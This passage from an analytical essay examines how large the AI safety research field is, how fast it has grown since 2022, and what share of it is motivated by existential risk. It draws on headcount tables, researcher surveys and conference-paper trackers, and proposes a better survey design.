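Some of the growth from 400 to 1,100 FTEs comes from a longer list of organisations. Those on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for 680 FTEs, of which 386 are technical and 294 are not. From that baseline, the field grew by 61% to the 1,093 FTEs in his tables, whereas his headline figures imply growth of 175%. The difference is greatest outside technical research, where the higher baseline removes most of the apparent fivefold growth.

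But 680 is too high for 2022, because McAleese now assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. His count therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed when a reader who had been around at the time said the figure for 2015 was too high. The true growth since 2022 is probably between 61% and 175%.

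Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises his counts for past years upward, as if he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years. The reader suggested that if this pattern continues, the current count could be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and also changed his assumption about how they grow, so the revisions do not all come from newly discovered people.

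One known error instead inflated the count. The technical table originally listed Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader asked about the two rows, McAleese replaced them with one row of 30 FTEs. The correction removed 20 FTEs, about 3% of the technical total, but copies of the old table are still online.

### Where the researchers work

McAleese sorts organisations by research topic. Sorting the active ones by type of employer instead gives a rough idea of how many people work outside the non-profits that existential-risk funders have traditionally supported.

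| Employer | Technical FTEs | Other FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 131 | 53 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 100 |
| Leading AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Start-ups | 73 | 0 |
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 259 | 316 |
| **Total** | **604** | **489** |

Universities, governments and companies employ 57% of the technical researchers, 35% of the others and 47% of everyone on the list. A few rows are hard to classify. The government figure, for example, includes 15 FTEs at two Chinese bodies whose official status is less clear than UK AISI's.

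Counting every non-profit as an existential-risk organisation would overstate the share of people working on existential risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, mostly study how AI affects people and power today.

Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ 243 of the technical FTEs, or 40%, but more than half of those 243 are at non-profits. METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, have 50 between them. UK AISI has another 50, and Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, has 29. Founding dates are a poor substitute for asking people when they entered the field, because a new organisation can easily hire people who were already in it and an old one can hire newcomers.

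Readers thought the company figures looked low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, not 30. McAleese said he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he might be underestimating them. His figures of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind are at or above the top of the ranges he used to estimate the cost of company safety teams. Doubling the leading companies' technical staff from 90 to 180 would raise the share outside non-profits from 57% to 63%.

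### Missing academics and broad research centres

An academic who works on technical safety raised a more serious objection, arguing that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. He said that many researchers do safety work at institutions that do not use the label, and that some work on little else. He suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes in "responsible AI". The technical table lists 16 active university groups, only one in China.

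McAleese accepted the main point. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods, and who would not appear in his count. He considered adding an "other" category for such people and asked readers to name organisations he had missed.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge raised the opposite problem. McAleese had given the centre 25 FTEs, but its staff also work on ethics and the humanities, and perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. The researcher expected the same of other broad institutes. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organisation and might have guessed too high.

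The missing academics matter much more than the broad centres. Reducing the Leverhulme Centre to a quarter of its listed size removes about 19 FTEs, or 4% of the non-technical total. If the true technical count is 50% higher than the listed one and all the missing people work outside non-profits, the share outside non-profits rises from 57% to 71%. If the true count is double the listed one, that share is 79%. These are upper limits, since some of the missing people must work at non-profits. Estimates of the existential-risk share based on the headcount will still tend to be too high, because people connected to the existential-risk community are the easiest for McAleese to find.

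### Why an employer does not reveal a motive

A complete list of employers would not be enough to determine the existential-risk share under the motive rule. McAleese's table lists Roman Yampolskiy in his own row as a university researcher. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). David Krueger, who leads a university group with 15 FTEs, co-wrote the 2020 report on existential safety with Critch. It would be a mistake to count Yampolskiy and Krueger's group as mainstream academia just because they work at universities, although Krueger's students may have different motives from his.

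The mistake is just as easy to make with non-profits. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly 20-fold in three years, and the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A programme that selective will attract ambitious people who want a good start in AI research, whatever they think about extinction.

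Researchers may also conceal their reasons from the people they work with most closely. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a doctoral student whose adviser wants to beat benchmarks and build human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student was interested in AI and society rather than extinction, but someone worried about extinction could do the same.

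The employer table is consistent with very different existential-risk shares among technical researchers, as two hypothetical cases show. If 60% of the technical staff at non-profits and 10% of those elsewhere are motivated mainly by existential risk, the share is 31%. If the proportions are 95% and 50%, it is 69%.

### What recent surveys asked

Three surveys published in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about how researchers regard extinction, but none asked safety researchers why they do their work.

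Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 of them (10%) replied. He found most of his safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. They strongly disagreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

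The gap is large, but very few safety researchers took part. Field puts them at 9.3% of the sample, which would be ten people out of 111, but his percentages for the four occupational groups exactly fit a total of 86, with eight safety researchers. Every average he reports for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the questions about risk. Seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent several hundred safety researchers.

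The wording of Field's questions also affects how concerned the other groups appear. Academics leaned slightly towards the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, yet they agreed fairly strongly (3.95) that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks. Someone estimating concern among academics could cite the first answer to portray them as sceptical or the second to portray them as worried.

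Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together technical, social-science and policy researchers. They also recruited openly on social media, so they could not calculate a meaningful response rate. Respondents rated four scenarios, including one in which AI systems with misaligned goals take control of humanity's future or cause its extinction. They rated this scenario and biased decision-making as riskier than the erosion of programming skills or the loss of minority languages.

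Bo and colleagues defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely could still rate its risk as high because of its severity. Concern about extinction might never have influenced that researcher's choice of topic. The ratings also differed little between technical, social-science and governance researchers, so they would be a poor way to distinguish safety researchers worried about extinction from AI ethics researchers.

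The largest survey covers AI researchers in general. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who began the questionnaire. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the researchers analysed 4,260 responses.

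Survey respondents were asked to describe in their own words the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned misinformation or jobs. Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the proportion was about the same in universities and industry. This is further evidence that, at least among AI researchers at large, where people work is a poor guide to how much extinction concerns them.

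The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, 2% mentioned advanced AI, and 1% mentioned people losing their agency or sense of meaning. Including all of these would raise the figure to at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some people in those categories may well have had existential risk in mind, but others clearly did not.

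Asking researchers about probability gives a very different impression. In an AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI, according to Field. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can believe that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about misuse, perhaps because it is already happening. Neither answer establishes why that researcher works on robustness.

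It would also be wrong to apply the 3.4% to newcomers in AI safety, who chose to enter the field and so are probably more worried than the average AI researcher. But the difference might be small if many of them came because safety had become popular and new grants were available. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

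### Recruiting through existential-risk networks

Surveys of the people most central to the field have the most biased samples. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety was a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The organisers had invited them because of their work on such risks, so the estimate was bound to be high.

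Longer interviews have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts and acknowledges that all of them were already at least somewhat persuaded that AI was an existential risk. A doctoral project at Boston College, announced in *seeking participants for study of ai safety researchers*, is closer to what an estimator needs because its subject is how safety researchers find meaning and motivation. But the student sought interviewees on an effective altruism forum, where a university roboticist with an NSF grant would be unlikely to see the invitation.

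A higher response rate doesn't solve this. In 2021 a researcher sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied, a far higher rate than in any of the three recent surveys. But everyone who received the questions already worked on long-term risk, and the researcher warned in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

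People who hear about a survey through their networks can also have reasons to answer that are unrelated to its questions. One person completed a survey of alignment researchers after seeing it promoted in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and was especially keen to take part because the camp's funding was in doubt at the time.

Newcomers from mainstream machine learning are the least likely to receive the invitation, and their motives are the most in doubt, so the existential-risk share under the motive rule is probably too high.

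### Designing a better survey

A better survey would start with people who have written AI safety papers, whether or not they belong to a safety organisation. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025) shows that this is feasible. Its researchers chose key papers in 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and invited the first authors along with some other specialists. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) completed at least part of the survey. A random sample of all authors would be better for measuring motives, though, because people who wrote key papers are more likely to be established figures.

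The organisers would have to publish the list of topics they used to find the papers, since a broad list would bring in more people with no interest in extinction. They would also need a separate sample of policy staff and company researchers who rarely publish. A reader of *survey for alignment researchers* asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. If the organisers asked how much working time each person spends on safety, they could report results in full-time equivalents and let others choose their own threshold for who counts.

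The central questions could be short.

| Question | Form of answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| What is your main reason for working on your current safety topic? | Own words, then a choice between reducing existential risk, reducing other harms, scientific interest, career or funding, and an employer's decision | Motive |
| What would you work on if funding for AI safety ended? | Own words | Commitment to the field |
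| In what year did you first spend at least a fifth of your time on AI safety? | Year | Date of entry |
| When did you begin research on AI of any kind? | Year | Whether a newcomer to safety was already an AI researcher |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century? | Percentage | Belief about the risk |

The question about probability should come last, on a separate page, so that it does not prompt people to mention extinction as their reason. It can't replace the question about motive, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may still work full-time to reduce it, given the stakes, and a researcher who puts it at 20% may study interpretability because the mathematics is interesting. Many people will have several reasons, so the organisers should also let them divide 100 points between the options.

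The two questions about dates would fix a weakness in the survey by Bo and colleagues. Of the 93 respondents, 38 (41%) reported three years of experience or less, which suggests that they started in about 2023 or later. But the questionnaire asked about experience in research on AI or related topics, while the published table describes the answers as experience in AI safety and ethics. A computer scientist who began working on AI in 2015 and turned to safety in 2024 could therefore have reported ten years of experience despite being new to safety.

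Who runs a survey may influence who answers it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected effective altruism had influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions, because the organisation had received money from funders in that movement. Saphra compared academics' suspicion of the existential-risk community to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who feel that way may well ignore a questionnaire from an existential-risk organisation. A sponsor known for criticising the focus on extinction could put off researchers who share that focus. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, present their 3% result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. A university survey centre funded by both sides would probably be the best organiser.

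Even with a neutral sponsor, non-response could skew the survey. If existential risk were the main motive of 20% of safety researchers, and they were three times as likely as their colleagues to respond, the survey would show 43%. Paying people more may not help. An organiser of the AI Impacts survey wrote that sending $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. It would be more useful to ask a random sample of non-respondents only about their motive, by telephone or through a colleague they know.

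The sample also has to be large enough to compare newcomers with people who entered before 2023. With 200 respondents in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about ten percentage points, so a 30-point difference would be easy to detect but a five-point difference would not. At a 10% response rate, getting that many respondents means inviting around 4,000 authors, far fewer than the UCL team contacted.

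## Measuring the newcomers' share of published safety papers

Papers are easier to count than researchers, and conference archives go back to well before the newcomers arrived. The most useful count for measuring dilution is the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in 2026. Its creators, who had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The dataset excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

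### How the tracker works

The creators processed the papers in four steps:

1. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for work on misalignment and the most advanced models.
2. The safety papers were sorted into 17 subjects and scored on how central safety was to each of them.
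3. A keyword search of the full texts looked for tracked organisations, meaning the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list that the creators had drawn up.
4. A language model checked each match, separated affiliations and acknowledgements from passing mentions, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
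|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. That fits an influx of researchers after ChatGPT, allowing about a year for research and review.

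The 2026 row understates the latest growth because it covers two conferences instead of three. ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers between them in 2025. If 6.1% of those were on safety, as in the three conferences together, the two had about 430 safety papers, less than half the 999 they had in 2026. If 8.3% of NeurIPS papers are on safety, it could add about 440 more by accepting as many papers as in 2025, or about 750 by growing as fast as the other two did.

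### From 56% to 16%

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers came from tracked organisations. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text the creators could obtain did. The tracked share fell from 56% to 16%, although tracked organisations published 30 times as many papers, because other safety papers increased from 4 to 804. These totals show that the tracked share was diluted, with no sign that tracked organisations' work was displaced, though they might have published even more without the newcomers.

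The 56% is almost useless as a baseline because reclassifying a single paper would change it by 11 percentage points. The tracker's overall totals give a better one. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text have a verified connection to a tracked organisation. Excluding papers from 2019 and 2026 leaves about 445 of 1,320 for 2020 to 2025, or 34%. From that baseline, the tracked share fell by about half.

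Even 34% may be too high. The creators write that the tracked organisations publish more every year. If 150 papers in 2026 is their record, they published at most about 300 in 2024 and 2025 combined, so at least 145 of the 445 must come from 2020 to 2023. There were only 206 safety papers in those four years, which would make the tracked share about 70%, higher than in 2019. Perhaps 2026 is not the record, since the 2026 count doesn't include NeurIPS. Or the 600 may include looser connections than the 150 does, such as a single co-author at a tracked company. In that case the fall was smaller, which would fit the creators' description of the tracked share as "slightly shrinking".

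The tracker's data files are public, so an analyst can settle this by applying one standard to every year. The years 2020 to 2023 would together give a baseline of 206 papers, which is enough to measure a large fall and excludes the 2024 jump. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that the tracked share fell from at most about a third to 16%.

### Why 16% is not the existential-risk share

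The tracked organisations include AI companies. Counting every affiliation, Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If no paper involved two of these companies, they would account for 39% of the 600 connected papers. Some of the companies' researchers surely work on safety because they fear extinction, but others may have been assigned to make a product more reliable.

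The way lead organisations were chosen also makes the share harder to measure. MATS, the training programme, has the most papers with 48, followed by Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The creators credit a training programme with hosting a paper even if only the acknowledgements name it, but credit a company only if it led the work. They also admit to being lax in crediting Mila with papers that its members co-wrote or mentored. Many Mila researchers have no particular connection to existential risk, so Mila's lead on a paper is little evidence of motive.

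Authors outside the tracked organisations affect the existential-risk share more, because there are so many of them. Suppose existential risk motivates half of the 150 tracked papers from 2026 and 2% of the other 804. The share under the motive rule is then about 10%. If the proportions are instead 90% and 30%, the share is about 39%. No survey has established which pair of proportions is closer to the truth.

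The creators estimate that the search also missed around 10% of affiliations, for instance when authors thank a mentor deep in an appendix. If the same proportion of papers is missing, the count rises from 150 to 167 and the tracked share to between 17% and 18%. This correction is small unless the list itself has large gaps. Its creators come from the existential-risk community's networks, or at least have funding from them, so they probably know those organisations better than most.

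The funder rule applies more directly to acknowledgements. Of the safety papers with available text, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. At most 138 papers, or 6%, therefore acknowledge at least one of the three.

The 6% is far below the 79% of 2024 grants that McAleese's table attributes to existential-risk funders. This is partly because researchers at a non-profit may not thank the foundation that funds the whole organisation. The keyword list could also miss some recent grants if it doesn't include Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since 2025. But the main reason is probably that most conference papers come from people on university or company salaries, or on general science grants, which don't appear in a table of AI safety grants. The 6% is a minimum for the share of papers these funders supported, because some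 grants go unacknowledged.

The topic rule gives no single answer either. The tracker's creators considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people could disagree. Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) offers criteria that such a score might use. It includes work that specifies which properties of an AI system make an existential catastrophe much more or less likely, and ways to measure them. The tracker's classifier did not require any link to existential risk, so a paper on a new way to trick a chatbot into swearing could count as safety research even if its authors never considered whether the trick mattered for human survival.

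An older database, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, instead selected papers by motive. It collected work "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. In the discussion of the database, a compiler called papers by Hendrycks very borderline and leaned towards leaving one out, reasoning that someone would have written it even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. But Hendrycks's posts on pragmatic AI safety made clear that he was worried about it.

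### Who the newcomers are

A paper without a tracked organisation may still be by established researchers, such as people who have studied robustness since 2015. Newcomers may also have written some of the papers from tracked organisations, because some of these organisations began only after 2022 and older ones have hired new people. To measure new entrants, an analyst would have to match authors across years and find when each first published on safety.

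The yearly totals suggest that most authors would turn out to be new to safety at these three conferences. There were 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. If each had five authors and nobody appeared twice, 570 people wrote them. Those people could have written only a fraction of the 999 papers in 2026, unless they were extraordinarily productive or very few of them worked on each paper.

Many of these people may have changed their research only slightly. A researcher who used to attack image classifiers and now attacks language models might be doing much the same work for the same reasons, but the earlier papers would probably be classed as reliability and the later ones as safety. Matching authors across years should therefore include papers in the reliability class. Otherwise, an established robustness researcher will be counted as someone who entered the field in 2024.

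### A second count, with ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found nearly the same growth in a larger set of papers. The study classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. The ten were the tracker's three conferences, AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing and three on ethics.

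The ten-conference count was 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The tracker's shares were similar, at 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. Its paper counts are lower almost entirely because it doesn't cover seven of the ten conferences. If both counts include the same 744 papers from the three shared conferences in 2025, the other seven accepted 538 safety papers, or 6.9% of their total.

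The agreement would be stronger confirmation if the two teams had used less similar methods. Both used DeepSeek models and four classes with almost the same names and boundaries, so any systematic mistake in how those models classify abstracts could appear in both series. The agreement does show that the rise in safety papers is not limited to three conferences.

Silva and Oduro did more to check their classifier than the tracker's creators reported doing. They first kept every paper that might be about safety, then removed those in which safety was only a side note. The first stage left 3,172 papers and the second left 2,182, so stopping after the first would have raised the count of safety papers by 45%.

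They then gave samples to Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage for either safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough to pass the second. The 85% figure overstates the classifier's reliability, because most papers pass the second stage and two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second.

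One of the two researchers also judged the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's model on 29 of 34 second-stage decisions. At the first stage, the study's model was wrong in 18 of 30 cases, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped. The yearly totals are therefore uncertain, but the first-stage and final series rise together, so the errors can't explain a 38-fold increase.

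This study can confirm how fast the number of published safety papers, the denominator of the tracked share, grew. It cannot show how much of that growth came from outside the existential-risk community, because it did not search for organisations or funders.

### Why one count finds 585 papers and another 56,000

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a far broader definition, counting research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with few harmful side effects. ETO trained a classifier on this definition and applied it to a large collection of scholarly articles with English titles and abstracts. The results include work on fairness and bias, and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training examples.

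In its first count, for 2017 to 2022, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found 30,000 AI safety articles, which made up 2% of all AI research. It put growth over that period at 315%. An update for 2018 to 2023 raised the total to about 45,000, with growth of 312%. ETO found that AI research as a whole was growing too, so the share was still about 2%. ETO's latest tables, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

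The tracker lists 585 safety papers for the same six years, about one for every 96 in ETO's count. Much of the gap arises because the tracker covers only three conferences. Those conferences accepted fewer than 32,000 papers across all subjects in that time, so they could not have supplied ETO's 56,000 safety papers under any definition of safety.

Different definitions of safety explain much of the rest. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition, and only 27% of 1,882 papers that the earlier study had called safety met it. They classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. Because the papers were the same, the change in definition alone accounts for the difference.

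| Count | Where the papers come from | What safety includes | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2019–2024 | Three machine-learning conferences | Misalignment, misuse and understanding of advanced models | 585 | 1.9% |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020–2024 | Ten conferences | Nearly the same | 900 | 1.8% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Scholarly articles in English | Also fairness, general reliability and more | About 45,000 | About 2% |

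The three percentages in the last column are nearly identical by coincidence. The first two use a narrow definition of safety and cover conferences where it is popular, while the third uses a broad definition and covers all of AI research. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the counts agree about the size of the field.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's editions are also unreliable as a time series. The American share of articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21%, and the implied number fell from about 13,500 in the second edition to 11,829 in the third, even though the third covers busier years. American researchers are unlikely to have published less. The observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is a likelier explanation. Growth within one edition is safer to use.

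In the latest edition, the number of articles with an American author grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 365% for those with a Chinese author and 1,481% for those with an Indian author. The tracker's count of safety papers grew 41-fold over the same years. If broadly defined safety research in the United States grew by only two-thirds while the narrower kind multiplied, some of the new papers on advanced models probably came from researchers who already did other safety work. The growth in China and India is more likely to have come from new researchers, and existential-risk funders would have paid for little of it, since most of their grantees are American or British.

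Outsiders can't test this properly because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) can't release the underlying data under its licences. Semafor also reports that ETO's parent centre at Georgetown had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The definition includes so much other work that the count hardly seems designed to make existential risk look large. But because of Open Philanthropy's funding, an article by ETO's own staff could count towards the existential-risk share under the funder rule, whatever its subject.

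The tracker's narrower definition is better for estimating dilution because it compares existential-risk organisations with others who work on related subjects. Using ETO's total as the denominator would make the existential-risk organisations' share tiny in every year, even before any newcomers arrived.

### What conference counts leave out

The tracker counts only papers accepted at leading conferences, and much safety research is never submitted to them. It excludes workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, as well as papers that reviewers rejected. Silva and Oduro consider this an important limitation and describe their results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. They also left out special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a team with a new test for dangerous behaviour might well publish.

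These omissions probably lower the tracked share, because university researchers need conference papers for their careers, while staff at a non-profit can publish a report on their own website. To see how much the choice of venue could matter, suppose tracked organisations produced one such report for each of their 150 conference papers in 2026, and nobody else produced any. Counting the reports would raise their share from 16% to 27%. That assumption is extreme, since university groups write unpublished preprints too.

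Adding forum posts or papers from organisations' own websites would bias the count towards the existential-risk community. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another database, was being extended to include posts from LessWrong and similar forums. These range from substantial research to short comments, and counting each as one paper would skew the result heavily. A reader of *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 papers, recommended collecting papers from organisations' websites and expected to find 400 to 500. But this method could miss papers by professors who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

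Company research is also hard to count. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) warn that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves. In a dataset that draws on five dominant AI companies, they identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%. This is well above the tracker's share for any year, partly because they included reliability and looked only at generative AI.

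Automated searches can miss even published company work. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research checked the data behind *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* and found about half of that team's output missing and two other papers mislabeled. The study's author replied that people had reviewed the labels before publication, which addresses the mislabeling better than the missing papers. If the tracker's searches had similar gaps, its estimate that 10% of affiliations are missing would be too low.

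Counting papers also gives a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a result that changes how people train models. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* guessed that effective altruists had done about 70% of the field's work, weighted by value. The guess was about an earlier period, and the commenter thought that alignment needs researchers who concentrate on it. For tracked organisations to contribute 70% of the value with 16% of the papers, their average paper would have to be more than 12 times as valuable as the average paper by anyone else.

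Citations would be one check on such a claim, but authors in the same community tend to cite each other. The tracker's creators suggest studying whether papers from tracked organisations cite independent ones. Studying the reverse would be just as informative. If most of the 804 other papers from 2026 cite work by existential-risk organisations, those organisations still strongly influence the subject even though they write a small share of its papers.

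## Judging whether the newcomers changed what counts as safety research

Counts of safety papers use one definition of safety for every year, but the definition that people use may have changed since 2022. Three changes are easy to confuse. Researchers may have taken up new subjects, or begun to call their old subjects safety. Governments, companies and funders may also have changed what the word covers in their own rules.

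The existential-risk share can fall when researchers relabel existing work as safety research, even if nobody changes what they study. Suppose 30 of a field's 100 papers are existential-risk work, and robustness researchers start to describe their 300 papers as safety research. The share falls from 30% to 7.5%.

| Change | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Subjects that barely existed before 2023 now fill many papers, most of them by newcomers | Newcomers and established researchers write about the same subjects in similar proportions |
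| Old subjects newly called safety | The same authors do similar work before and after 2022, but only their later abstracts mention safety | The authors already used the word before 2023, or changed their problems as well as their vocabulary |
| New official meaning | An institution rewrites its remit and its spending follows | An institution changes its name but funds the same work |

### The subjects of safety papers

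The tracker of three machine-learning conferences gives each of its 2,328 safety papers one main subject. Silva and Oduro did the same for the 2,182 safety papers in the ten conferences they studied. The table shows the six largest subjects in the tracker and four smaller ones that are central to existential-risk research.

| Subject | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
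| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more able than their supervisors) | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
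| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Their growth is the best evidence that the field gained new subjects, but these subjects are still small, with only 34 conference papers on scheming and deception in eight years.

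In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Interpretability therefore declined relative to robustness in their count, although it grew relative to robustness in the other. The counts differ for the early years, perhaps partly because Silva and Oduro class the robustness of image models as reliability research, which leaves fewer early robustness papers under safety. The early samples are also small. The 56% represents 19 of 34 papers, and the tracker has only 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022.

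Silva and Oduro link the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers a new kind of system to attack and constrain. Established researchers could respond to chatbots as easily as newcomers could, so the timing of the shift does not show who changed the field. Tracking which authors published on each subject from year to year could settle the question.

Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, although the number of papers on the subject went from six to about eight. Its share fell because the number of safety papers on other subjects at these conferences grew much faster.

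The narrow topic rule can also be applied roughly to this breakdown. Scheming, control, agent foundations and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) account for 75 of the tracker's papers, or 3%. Adding scalable oversight and monitoring brings the total to 292, or 13%. Both figures leave out some relevant work, because a paper that uses interpretability to detect lying would probably appear under interpretability.

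### Old subjects under a new name

Much of the variety in safety research is older than the new funding. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that the papers challenge the view that AI safety is primarily about existential risk.

They searched two large indexes of scholarly literature for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential works added 117. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

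Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining papers into eight groups by the risk they address. The largest group covers problems with noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, includes work on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

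The review's search ended on 1 November 2023, one day after NSF announced its first safety awards. None of the grants described in earlier sections could have paid for more than a few of the papers it found, if any. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers were publishing on a wide range of safety problems before most of the newcomers arrived.

It is weaker evidence that those researchers thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Searching for "robust" was bound to return many papers on noise and outliers, since robustness to noise is an old topic in statistics. One cluster of papers covers support vector machines and random forests, which long predate chatbots. Requiring a safety motivation should have removed papers that used "robust" in a purely statistical sense, but reviewers had to judge which papers met that requirement.

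The review also left out nearly all preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where existential-risk researchers published much of their work. Peer-reviewed research could have been broad while the community that called itself AI safety was narrow. Comparing a narrow count for 2022 with a broad one for 2026 would therefore treat older peer-reviewed work as new.

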